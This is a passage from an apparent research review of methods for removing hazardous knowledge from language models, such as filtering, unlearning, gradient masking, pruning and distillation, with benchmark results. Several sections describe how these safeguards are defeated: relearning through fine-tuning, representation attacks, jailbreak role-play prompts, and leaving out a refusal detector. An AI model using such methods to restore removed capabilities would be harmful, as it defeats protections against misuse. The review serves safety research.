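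Restricting the corpus may hurt a narrow model less than these figures suggest. *It's All Training* cites an experiment in which mixing seven parts junk with one part useful text cut a model's capacity for the useful knowledge by a factor of 20. Removing irrelevant text can therefore help a small model learn what it needs. The loss of breadth is harder to make up for, because a patient may describe a symptom in slang or mention a job, hobby or recipe that doesn't appear in any medical text.

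The developer can cover some of this with general text such as fiction, cookery, sports reports and parliamentary debates. A model can learn ordinary language from these, and they contain much less dual-use material than research papers. They're also closer to the everyday writing that Comma seemed to lack.

### Training only on the retain set

Sasaki and colleagues trained a model of about 1 billion parameters from random initial weights, using only examples of what it should keep and no general text. They used 40,000 medical examples in one run and 40,000 mathematical examples in another. Their main method, Exclusive Unlearning, starts from a finished model instead.

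Both runs scored close to zero. The medical model produced strings of repeated words or commas, and the mathematical model sometimes wrote a number inside unnatural text. The team concluded that their approach has to start from a model that can already use language.

That conclusion holds for a retain set of this size, but it doesn't rule out training from scratch on approved text. Even at 500 tokens each, which is probably an overestimate, 40,000 examples would provide only 20 million tokens. The rule of thumb for a model this large is 20 billion, a thousand times as many. SYNTH's developers successfully trained a smaller model from random weights, using only text from a controlled list of sources. The list has to include ordinary language as well as the medical knowledge, and covering both takes far more text than a typical fine-tuning dataset contains.

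### Missing hazard tests

These experiments are better evidence about the models' abilities than about their hazards. Kandpal and colleagues tested Comma on knowledge, common sense and coding, and Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on language, science, history and following instructions. Neither team reported a hazard test such as WMDP-Bio. An automated tool rated SYNTH's text as highly as Wikipedia's for safety, but it rated the documents rather than a model trained on them, and a model can learn dual-use biology from reputable documents.

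The most useful evidence would be a hazard score for a model with several billion parameters, trained on a corpus that specialists had vetted for hazards. Comma and TypewriterLM are large enough, but their developers selected the training text for legal and historical reasons. The closest substitute is the hazard testing in *Deep Ignorance*, but those models were trained on data selected with a blocklist.

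Comma's weights are public, so anyone could test it on WMDP-Bio. It would probably score well above chance. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, which was about the same size, scored 50% after training on 550 billion tokens. The version of Comma with the shorter training run was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, almost a third of them from the two collections of research papers.

A test of an approved corpus should also include a relearning attack. A model trained on almost no biology would probably take longer to learn a dangerous topic in it than a model missing only that topic, because the attacker would have to teach it the background too. The medical company couldn't count on this advantage, because its model needs much of that background for its intended use.

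## Removing listed knowledge from a trained model

A company that starts from a trained model cannot choose what the model was trained on, but it can try to remove knowledge by unlearning. The forget set, a collection of examples of what the model should lose, works as a blocklist. Unlearning does not target subjects missing from the forget set, although the model may lose some knowledge of them by accident.

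### The forget and retain terms

Most methods minimise the two-part loss described earlier, L = L_forget + α · L_retain, and differ mainly in the forget term. At each point in a text, a model passes the text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a representation, and then gives every possible next token a probability. An unlearning method can act on the representations or on the probabilities.

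| Method | Forget term | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | log p(x) | Makes the model worse at predicting hazardous text |
| Maximum entropy | Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | Makes every possible next token equally likely |
| RMU | ‖h − c·u‖² | Drags the representation of hazardous text to a meaningless point |
| Circuit breaking | max(0, cos(h, h₀)) | Turns the representation at right angles to the original one |

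The probability the model gives to a hazardous text x is p(x), and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible next token. The model's current representation of the text is h, and the original model's is h₀. The direction u is chosen at random and then fixed, and c sets how far to push the representation along it. The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

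In gradient difference, the retain term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. RMU and circuit breaking instead penalise any change in the model's representations of the retain text.

Gradient difference reverses ordinary training for the forget set. Its forget term has no lower limit, so training keeps changing the model even after it predicts hazardous text very badly, and the damage can spread to unrelated abilities. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common variant, makes these updates smaller as the text becomes less likely than it was under the original model.

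Maximum entropy has a natural stopping point, because its loss term can't fall further once all tokens are equally likely. It also aims more directly to make the model ignorant. A model trained by gradient difference may learn to avoid the right answer, and if it does so reliably, it still contains information about that answer.

Li and colleagues developed RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes a model's internal representations of hazardous text in a chosen direction. Later layers then receive nothing useful about the text, and the model tends to produce gibberish. An early version calculated a direction for each topic by comparing a prompt that called the model a novice with one that called it an expert. The usual version picks a direction at random. The early version, which adjusted only three layers, lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP-Bio from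 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's score on the MMLU exam questions fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended RMU into a defence against jailbreaks. They found that turning the representation away from the original worked better than pushing it toward a random target. The forget term dominates early in training, but the forget and retain terms have equal weight by the end. For models that already refuse harmful requests, the forget set contains harmful answers without the requests, so the model learns to break down partway through a harmful answer, whichever jailbreak produced it. Averaged over ten test conditions, Llama-3-8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of conversational ability.

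### Hazards missing from the forget set

Unlearning works only from the examples that the developer supplies, so the developer has to hope that the effect spreads to the rest of the subject. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 questions that they had withheld from WMDP-Bio because they were too sensitive to publish. Their models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the removal extended to dangerous facts that the public test doesn't cover. But the withheld questions reflect the same project's view of the threats, so the result is little evidence about hazards that nobody on the project had considered.

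Unlearning also removes harmless knowledge close to what is listed. The model lost introductory virology partly because of the retain set. Li and colleagues had collected biology texts for the model to keep, but unlearning worked better with general encyclopedia text, because text close to the forget set could teach the model the removed knowledge again. They therefore couldn't use the retain set to protect the subjects that most needed it. Unlearning will probably also remove knowledge of some unlisted hazards close to a listed one.

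How far unlearning spreads beyond the listed facts depends on the method. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found that RMU did better than gradient difference when the forget set covered the right subject but not necessarily the exact facts in the test. Gradient difference did best when the forget set used the same multiple-choice format as the test, a format an attacker would not normally use.

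Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that most methods assume a fixed forget set. If a developer learns about a new hazard, such as mirror bacteria, after finishing its model, it can run unlearning again. But each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have already damaged, so the damage builds up.

Barez and colleagues also argue that removing facts may not remove a capability. A fact is fairly local, but a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different subjects. A model that has lost its examples of software exploits might rebuild the ability from basic programming concepts. A model that has lost one chemical synthesis might find another route to a harmful product. The developer can't add the underlying knowledge to the forget set without removing much of what the model knows about programming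 or chemistry.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits what happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro, where most of the rise in hacking ability came from training that Moonshot did not class as security material. The argument applies less to arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from other knowledge. Removal can also create a hazard, since a coding assistant that no longer understands security flaws may introduce them into the software it writes.

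### Suppressed knowledge that returns

Even when a fact is in the forget set, unlearning often hides it instead of removing it. Experiments reviewed in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) restored most of an RMU model's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those examples couldn't have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. Another attack in those experiments altered the model's representations while it was running, without changing its weights, and brought its WMDP-Bio score back up to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

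Relearning attacks that use hazardous text are harder to interpret, because the attacker may be teaching the model the facts again. Deeb and Roger designed a test to rule this out:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four-fifths of them.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

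If the model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and only other events were in the fine-tuning data, then unlearning must have left that date in the weights. Deeb and Roger measured this with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the remaining fifth / accuracy of the original model on the same facts

Both models go through the same fine-tuning before the comparison.

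Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The facts came from historical events, general exam questions and a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. When unlearning left other abilities largely intact, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. The retain term doesn't seem to be why the knowledge remained. When they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, fine-tuning still recovered much of the model's knowledge of historical dates.

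The exception was a set of invented birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. After unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, but it was still high after RMU. They suspect fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easier to reverse. Studies that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

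A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the information is still in the weights, but a low rate doesn't prove that it is gone. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so recovering some facts wouldn't help recover the others. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as coding.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for the rapid recovery. A model's representations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along the many others, which hold more specific detail. Unlearning mostly changes the shared directions, and those are the changes that fine-tuning reverses fastest. Their approximation for one direction is

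share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−kσ²T)

where σ² is how much the representations vary along that direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and k is a constant. Suppose kσ² is 0.1 for a shared direction and 0.001 for a more specific one. Ten steps would reverse about 63% of the change along the shared direction but only 1% of the change along the specific one.

### Newer methods and stronger attacks

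Xiao and colleagues therefore steer unlearning away from the shared directions. Their best combination applies this idea to the loss and also uses a 2025 technique that applies a similar idea to the weight updates. They tested it on WMDP-Bio with the method of Deeb and Roger:

| Model | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | WMDP-Bio after relearning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
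| With the 2025 technique | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| With both | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The original model scored 64.0% on WMDP-Bio and 65.1% on MMLU. The last two rows also use a different forget term from RMU, so the gain over RMU doesn't come from the new directions alone. Still, a score of 26.4% after relearning is close to guessing, and the model lost very little general knowledge. Xiao and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

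*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a gain of similar size for another method, which supplements NPO with protection against relearning. After relearning on 60 samples, the model with only NPO answered 63% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and the protected model answered 36%. An attacker could easily collect more than 60 samples.

A defence can also look strong because the attack was badly tuned. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, attacked nine treated versions of Llama-3.1-8B at five learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At the lowest rate, seven of the nine versions were still below 60% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps, so most of the defences would have appeared to work if this were the only rate tested. At the highest, all nine passed 60% after an average of 20 to 66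 steps.

The strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* took 126 steps at the highest rate. At the next rate down, it was still below 48% after 510 steps, while the nine treated models needed at most 70 steps to pass 60%. The comparison is rough because the filtered model has a different design and training history, but it fits the earlier evidence that filtering lasts longer.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently informed attacker can undo a broad class of defences that work by slowing down fine-tuning, though doing so makes the model larger. They didn't test Xiao and colleagues' combination or the 2025 technique it uses, so their results don't refute the combination. Developers considering it for an open-weight model should probably wait until someone has attacked it at a similar range of learning rates.

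### Confining hazardous knowledge during training

*Beyond Data Filtering* introduced Selective Gradient Masking in December 2025. This version of gradient routing prepares for removal during training. After each batch of text, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of each weight's adjustment. Gradient routing controls which weights receive their adjustments.

1. Before training, set aside a small part of every layer for the hazardous subject.
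2. For text labelled hazardous, use the whole model to make predictions but adjust only the set-aside weights.
3. For text labelled harmless, switch the set-aside weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. For unlabelled text, train the whole model as usual.
5. After training, delete the hazardous knowledge by setting the set-aside weights to zero.

The researchers tested this by training models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and trying to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared the method with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology. The strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which often contain some biology.

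At any given level of general knowledge, the model trained with masking was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. By the end of training, it was better at medicine, chemistry and environmental topics than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. Masking needed roughly 5% more computation to reach the same general performance as ordinary training.

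The researchers then fine-tuned each model until it was as good at biology as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU on a finished model | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million tokens |

The masked model may resist relearning partly because it is slightly worse in general. When the researchers compared it with a weakly filtered model that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general knowledge, the two relearned biology at about the same pace.

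Masking probably beat the strict filter at removal because both filters kept articles on other subjects that contain some biology. To study such missed text, the researchers needed data with fully reliable labels. They trained models of up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left some Spanish stories unlabelled.

Filtering became much less effective when even a few Spanish stories got through. With masking, the largest model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens when a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled. After deletion, it performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% as many. This leakage stayed at or below about 2% until 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. Measurements of the gradients suggest that leakage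 was low because unlabelled stories mostly adjusted the same weights that labelled stories had already trained for Spanish.

Masking made the model's English somewhat worse. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as a filtered model's was four-fifths of the way through training. Leakage could be higher for a real hazard, because weapons research is much harder to separate from ordinary virology than Spanish is from English.

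The models were too small for a useful WMDP test, so the results measure how well they predict text, not whether they could help with an attack. Biology also probably makes up a larger share of Wikipedia than hazardous material does of a real training corpus. The researchers expect a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt, as they could with filtered models.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on models with up to 5 billion parameters. In an 800-million-parameter model, they gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp a separate module each. A developer can switch on a different combination of modules for each group of users. Five versions cost a fifth as much to train as five separately filtered models. An open-weight developer would have to delete the hazardous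 modules before release, because anyone with the complete model could switch them back on.

As with filtering, larger models lost more of the removed subjects while still losing little of the retained ones. When some of the hazardous data was unlabeled, the method removed far more of the targeted capabilities than filtering did. The relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge.

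### Separating the effects of the list and the stage

Every method in the Wikipedia experiment targeted biology, so the experiment helps separate the effects of using a blocklist from the effects of editing a finished model. Only RMU started after training, and reversing its effect took about a seventh as much text as reversing the effect of masking or the strict filter. Shallow removal therefore seems to come mainly from editing a finished model, and an allowlist applied to finished weights, as in Exclusive Unlearning, could have the same problem. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that better methods might reduce it. A developer can also train a new model on the unlearned model's outputs, so that the old weights are no longer there to recover.

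A blocklist leaves gaps in coverage even when the developer acts earlier. Selective Gradient Masking catches unlabelled text only if it resembles labelled text, so knowledge of an unrelated hazard would remain after the deletion. The problem that Barez and colleagues describe also remains if a developer removes exploits but keeps programming. A narrow allowlist could avoid both problems, but only for a product that doesn't need programming.

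The damage to neighbouring subjects comes partly from listing what to remove and partly from editing a finished model. Any list needs a boundary between weapons research and ordinary virology, and the weak Wikipedia filter also made its model worse at subjects close to biology. During editing, retain examples from near the boundary can also bring back what the forget set removed.

Unlearning is still useful when someone discovers a hazard after training, because the developer can respond without repeating pretraining. If the model runs only on the developer's servers and users can't fine-tune it, even shallow removal may give some protection until the next training run. Unlearning after release does little for an open-weight model, because people can keep using the copies they already have.

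## Keeping only listed skills in a trained model

A company with a finished model can also list what the model should keep and try to erase everything else. Nobody can collect examples of everything else a model has learned, so Exclusive Unlearning, the method of Sasaki and colleagues, has the model generate those examples itself.

### How Exclusive Unlearning works

The method has three parts:

1. Have the model write 40,000 short exchanges between a user and an assistant, without giving it a topic.
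2. On that text, adjust the weights so that the model's predictions move towards uniform, meaning that every token in its vocabulary becomes equally likely to come next.
3. At the same time, train the model in the ordinary way on the retain set.

The approach assumes that what a model knows will show up in what it writes. When the team used Wikipedia or a large mixed corpus instead of the model's own text, unlearning was less effective against harmful requests.

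Training minimises a combined loss:

L = λ · L_forget + (1 − λ) · L_retain

L_forget is the average of log p(x) over the texts x that the model writes, and L_retain is the average of −log p(x) over the retain set. The forget term can be rewritten as

L_forget = KL(p ‖ u) − T log V

where KL measures how far the model's predictions p are from the uniform distribution u, T is the length of the text and V is the size of the vocabulary. Since T log V is constant, training can lower this term only by making the predictions more uniform. This is the maximum-entropy approach, applied to text from the model instead of a forget set.

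The number λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. At 0, the method is ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, and at 1, nothing protects the wanted skills. Sasaki and colleagues used 0.6 for most models and describe the method as robust to the choice. That seems right for their two larger models but not the smaller ones. OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, still answered 12% of one set of harmful questions at 0.8 and none at 0.95. A developer would therefore probably need some harmful questions to choose λ, even though the training uses none.

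The team's earlier Japanese paper, *排他的逆学習* (佐々木, 中山 and colleagues, 2026), used text the model had written before unlearning began, because a model loses the ability to write normal text as it forgets. It also tested replacing the uniform target with gradient ascent, but gradient ascent badly damaged the medical and mathematical skills the model was supposed to keep.

The protection also depends on how varied the model's self-written text is. With the team's chosen settings, Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, answered 0.3% of one set of jailbreak prompts. It answered 21.6% when the text was less varied, and 39.9% when user messages were 16 tokens long instead of 64. The chosen settings also limited each token to the 100 most likely options. Without that limit, the text became too random and the model answered 61.6%, more than the 51.1% it had answered before any unlearning. Specifying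 only what to keep doesn't guarantee that the model will forget everything else, because it forgets only what its own text covers.

### The refusal detector

After Exclusive Unlearning, a model responds to most requests outside its scope with gibberish, such as a sample that includes the words "arterial mosquito breakthrough". To avoid showing users this text, the system has the model generate 256 tokens and checks its predictions at 32 random positions. If those predictions are close enough to uniform, the user sees a fixed refusal instead.

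The check effectively measures the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Its threshold corresponds to a choice among about 150 equally likely tokens, and lowering it barely changed the results.

Part of the measured protection therefore comes from a detector. The team reported no attack success rates without it, so how much the detector contributes is unknown. Someone running a downloaded copy of the model could leave the detector out, but would then mostly get gibberish.

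*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a detector that leaves the model unchanged. It uses sparse autoencoders to learn how the model's internal features change from layer to layer on text within the permitted subject, then flags text that doesn't fit the pattern. The detector needs no examples of unwanted text, but anyone who removed it would have the whole original model.

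### Results for a medical assistant

Sasaki and colleagues used 40,000 medical instructions and answers as the retain set. To attack the model, they combined 100 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak prompts, such as requests to play a villain, and had another model judge whether each of the 2,000 answers was safe. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-1B. Preference training teaches a model to favour the safer of two answers. Both preference training and standard unlearning also included training on the retain set.

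| Training | Harmful questions answered | Jailbreak prompts answered | Medical exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 7.0% | 52.5% | 36.7% |
| Retain set alone | 16.0% | 48.6% | 38.2% |
| Standard unlearning | 0.0% | 21.0% | 39.0% |
| Preference training | 2.0% | 6.7% | 37.1% |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% |

Training a model only on the skills it should keep doesn't remove its other skills. After training on the retain set alone, the model answered nearly as many jailbreak prompts as before and more than twice as many plain harmful questions. The other three models in the study became easier to jailbreak. When the team used mathematics as the retain set, the share of plain harmful questions that Llama-3.2-1B answered rose from 7% to 61%, even though nothing in the mathematical examples encouraged this. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject probably weakens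 a model's earlier refusal training while leaving its knowledge in place. For example, fine-tuning a general model on medical text doesn't limit its knowledge to medicine.

Standard unlearning sometimes did as well as Exclusive Unlearning. In the mathematics experiment, standard unlearning reduced the jailbreak success rate to 0.6% or less on the two smallest models, but left it at 10.7% on Llama-3.2-3B and 42.0% on OLMo-2-7B. Exclusive Unlearning kept the rate at or below 0.1% on all four models.

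To find out why, the team compared the models' internal representations of different requests. A jailbreak prompt makes a harmful request look more like an ordinary one, which can move it out of the region that standard unlearning has erased. Exclusive Unlearning also erases the region for ordinary requests, so moving a harmful request there doesn't help.

The exam scores are a weak test of what the smallest model kept, because it was not far above guessing to begin with. OLMo-2-7B's score, which is more informative, fell from 50.6% to 47.5%, but training on the retain set alone lowered it to 48.0%. GPT-5 also rated the usefulness of OLMo-2-7B's answers to 1,000 real patient questions, and the average rating fell from 3.08 to 2.65 out of 5. The retain set alone again accounts for the drop. The quality of the retain set seems to affect the remaining medical ability more than the forgetting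 does.

### Abilities lost outside medicine

The same 7-billion-parameter model lost much of its general ability:

| Test | Guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | about 0% | 71.3% | 0.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 44.2% | 23.1% |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 25% | 59.6% | 35.4% |
| ARC, easier science questions | 25% | 76.3% | 47.9% |

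The method is supposed to cause most of these losses, but losing arithmetic could be a problem for a medical assistant that checks drug doses. The medical company would probably have to put worked dose calculations in its retain set and test that skill separately, because a general medical exam could easily miss the loss.

The science score also shows that forgetting was incomplete. Sasaki and colleagues list some of the unrelated requests that their detector did not classify as forgotten. Many are close to medicine, such as what to eat when ill or what genes are made of, and the team attributes the leakage to this closeness. But the list also includes a request for an apology email to a customer and a question about nuclear fusion.

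Dangerous biology is closer to medicine than either of those, so a medical model would probably keep some of it. The harmful questions in the experiment were general, and the team reported no result on WMDP-Bio. The near-zero attack success rates are therefore good evidence about hazards far from medicine, but provide little evidence about hazards inside the approved scope.

### The fairness of the comparison

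A model that refused every request would also have an attack success rate of 0%. Exclusive Unlearning is supposed to make a medical model refuse a request for a poem, whereas a preference-trained model should write the poem and refuse only harmful requests. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge the difference and don't claim that preference training is worse overall.

They didn't report how often their model refuses harmless requests, medical or otherwise. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) shows that leaving this out can hide a serious failure. One heavily pruned model for controlling household devices rejected four out of five valid commands, but would have looked robust on a test that used only impossible ones.

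The comparison with standard unlearning is fairer in one respect than the one with preference training, because the team gave only unlearning the same detector and fixed refusal. The medical company would learn more from a comparison with another allowlist, such as a fine-tuned medical model behind a filter that accepts only medical questions. If the filter blocked as many attacks and refused no more patients, the company would gain little from changing the weights, as long as it kept control of the weights.

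### Recovery after 400 examples

Further training can undo the effects of Exclusive Unlearning. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned a treated model on 400 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the attack success rate rose to about 40%. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and recommend it only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards.

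Listing what to keep therefore doesn't fix the shallow removal seen in blocklist unlearning. The medical company could still use the method on its own servers, but fine-tuning the model on new treatment guidelines might undo the protection, so the company would have to run the unlearning again after each update. The method would offer very little protection in an open-weight model.

Removed skills can be easier to learn than skills a model never had. In experiments with 300-million-parameter models, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) found that neither gradient ascent nor stopping the relevant training fully removed a grammatical skill. Models that had never learned the skill needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had learned and lost it.

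### Pruning a model to one skill

Deleting parts of a network might seem more permanent than adjusting them. Developers do this, called pruning, mostly to save memory. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied it as a way to make specialised models, which might also be safer. They gave each part of the network a score:

score = | average loss with the part − average loss without it |

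The averages come from examples of the wanted task only. The researchers deleted the parts with the lowest scores, then trained the remaining network briefly on the same task to repair the damage. This works like an allowlist, because by default it deletes any part that the wanted task doesn't need. But skills often share parts of the network and depend on one another, which can prevent this method from removing everything else cleanly.

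### Skills that depend on one another

To study dependence, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial puzzle. Each input contains a row of 64 ones and zeros, and the network has to predict whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four easy versions use four positions each, and a hard version uses all 16 of those positions.

The researchers trained 40 networks on the hard version alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. When the training data also included the easy versions, 27 of 40 learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. This is probably because a network can first learn to solve the four easy puzzles and then combine their answers.

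A developer who lists only the final skill may therefore leave out the prerequisites a model needs to learn it. The researchers call their puzzle fairly contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. It is unclear how strong the effect is in language models, but the list for an approved corpus should probably include prerequisites as well as the intended uses. A general model already has the prerequisites, so starting from one avoids the learning problem, but unlearning or pruning may then remove them.

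### Skills that share parameters

Another version of the puzzle had two unrelated groups of skills. Michaud and colleagues pruned each network as far as they could while keeping a skill from one group. In many networks, a little further training still brought back part of a skill from the other group. How much came back depended heavily on the network's initial random weights.

They got a cleaner separation by first training on the wanted skill with a penalty for every neuron in use:

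loss = L_wanted + β · Σ_g √(Σ θᵢ²)

The inner sum covers the weights θᵢ of one neuron, the outer sum covers all neurons g, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Neurons that contribute little to the wanted skill shrink towards zero. After this training and pruning, the researchers couldn't recover the unwanted skill.

The results on a language model were less encouraging for safety. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B to predict Python code and found that pruning and repair took less data than distilling a model of the same size or training one from scratch. But after enough repair training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores, so their method evidently hadn't found separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons. They also didn't test what the pruned model could still do outside Python, and its small size doesn't show that it lost any dangerous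 abilities.

Shrinking a model tends to remove its most fragile skills first, whether or not they are unwanted. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) found that how much a skill degrades depends largely on the task and its format, and that the pattern is similar across model families.

How a developer trains a model also affects how much other knowledge it loses when a skill is removed. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models on Wikipedia, using Selective Gradient Masking for anywhere from none to all of the training steps. More masking made the models' representations of biology more distinct from those of other subjects. They then left the set-aside weights in place and tried to remove biology by ordinary unlearning. Under two unlearning methods,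 the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the unmasked model for the same amount of forgetting. Under a third, they lost slightly less than the unmasked model. Masking could have changed other properties of the models too, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six.

Some skills may be too general to separate at all. *SCALPEL* (2026) reports attempts to remove 24 abilities from Llama-3.2-1B one at a time, in which broad abilities such as generating language were the hardest to isolate. Facts can instead be too scattered to remove cleanly. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that models often store the same fact separately for different kinds of task, so deleting the weights behind a multiple-choice answer may leave the model able to state the fact in a sentence.

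### Keeping half of a model's experts

Many large models have layers divided into separate blocks called experts, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, has 256 experts in each of these layers. If the experts specialised by subject, a developer could keep the medical ones and delete the rest.

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, tried this to save memory. They ran 25 examples from a subject through the model, scored each expert by how much it contributed, and kept the top 128 in each layer. When they chose experts separately for each subject, the average score across eight tests fell only from 67.2% to 66.6%. When they chose experts at random, it fell to 17.4%, so the choice mattered much more than in the Python experiment,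 where repair training had made up the difference.

The pruned models also kept a lot that nobody had listed:

| Experts kept for | Contest mathematics | Coding | Science | Medical licensing exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (all 256) | 77.1% | 63.3% | 70.9% | 92.7% |
| Mathematics | 79.2% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 46.4% |
| Coding | 38.0% | 61.1% | 39.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 64.6% | 53.6% | 70.1% | 75.9% |

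The model pruned for science kept about 85% of the original's coding score. *PreMoE* (2025) suggests that this is because different subjects rely on mostly the same half of the experts. It ranked DeepSeek-R1's experts separately for several subjects and found that the lists of the top 128, half of the total, had 80% to 86% of their experts in common, while the lists of the top two had only 4% to 16% in common.

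Deleting more experts would be more selective but could also destroy the wanted skill. When Dong and colleagues kept only 64 experts for medicine, DeepSeek-R1's score on the licensing exam fell from 92.7% to 26.6%. The related model DeepSeek-V3-0324, which doesn't reason at length before answering, still scored 84.6% with 64 experts. The team suspects heavy pruning damages a model's ability to sustain long reasoning.

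Pruning by blocklist was just as incomplete. Removing the experts that ranked highly only for mathematics lowered DeepSeek-R1's contest score from 77.1% to 67.3%, with little effect on science or coding. A developer that pretrains its own model could separate skills more cleanly by planning for it, as Roland and colleagues did with their removable modules.

### Pruning harmful answers

Pruning has worked better against a model's tendency to give harmful answers. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes removing, in small steps, weights linked to unsafe answers. This reduced one model's rate of unsafe answers from 22.8% to below 2% and its usefulness score from 8.07 to about 7. Removing 3% of the weights in a single pass reduced the usefulness score to 2.70.

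*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models produce many kinds of harmful answers through the same internal mechanism. After pruning aimed at that mechanism, a jailbroken Llama-3.1-8B often gave answers that resembled harmful ones but contained nothing a person could act on. If the mechanism is shared, a blocklist covering a few kinds of harm could also protect against unlisted kinds, which would weaken the case for an allowlist. But this approach might do little about dual-use knowledge. A question about viral vectors looks the same whether it comes from a gene therapist or a weapons maker, so answering it may never involve the mechanism for harmful answers.

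## Distilling the wanted behaviour into a new model

Unlearning and pruning both start from the old weights, which may still contain what the developer wanted to remove. Distillation instead trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs, as follows:

1. Give the teacher a piece of text.
2. Record the probability that it gives to every possible next token.
3. Adjust the student's weights so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

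Training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for the i-th possible token and qᵢ is the student's. The loss is zero when the two agree. This is soft distillation. In hard distillation, the student trains only on text that the teacher has written and never receives the probabilities.

A student that starts from random weights can learn about the teacher only from the outputs it is trained on. If the teacher's weights contain a nerve agent recipe but those outputs contain no hint of it, the student can't learn the recipe. The method's safety therefore depends on how much those outputs reveal.

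### Copying the outputs of a clean model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether copying the right outputs is enough to remove a skill. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the skill to remove. They also taught a 300-million-parameter model arithmetic, aiming to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division. For comparison, they trained a version of each model without the unwanted material.

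Two student models then learned to copy each clean model's outputs. One started from the ordinary trained model, which had already learned Korean or multiplication, and the other started from random weights. Both matched the clean model almost perfectly, even on the unwanted material.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the removed skill for 500 steps, at ten learning rates, and recorded the best result an attacker could get. The student that started from the trained model relearned the skill quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the clean model did.

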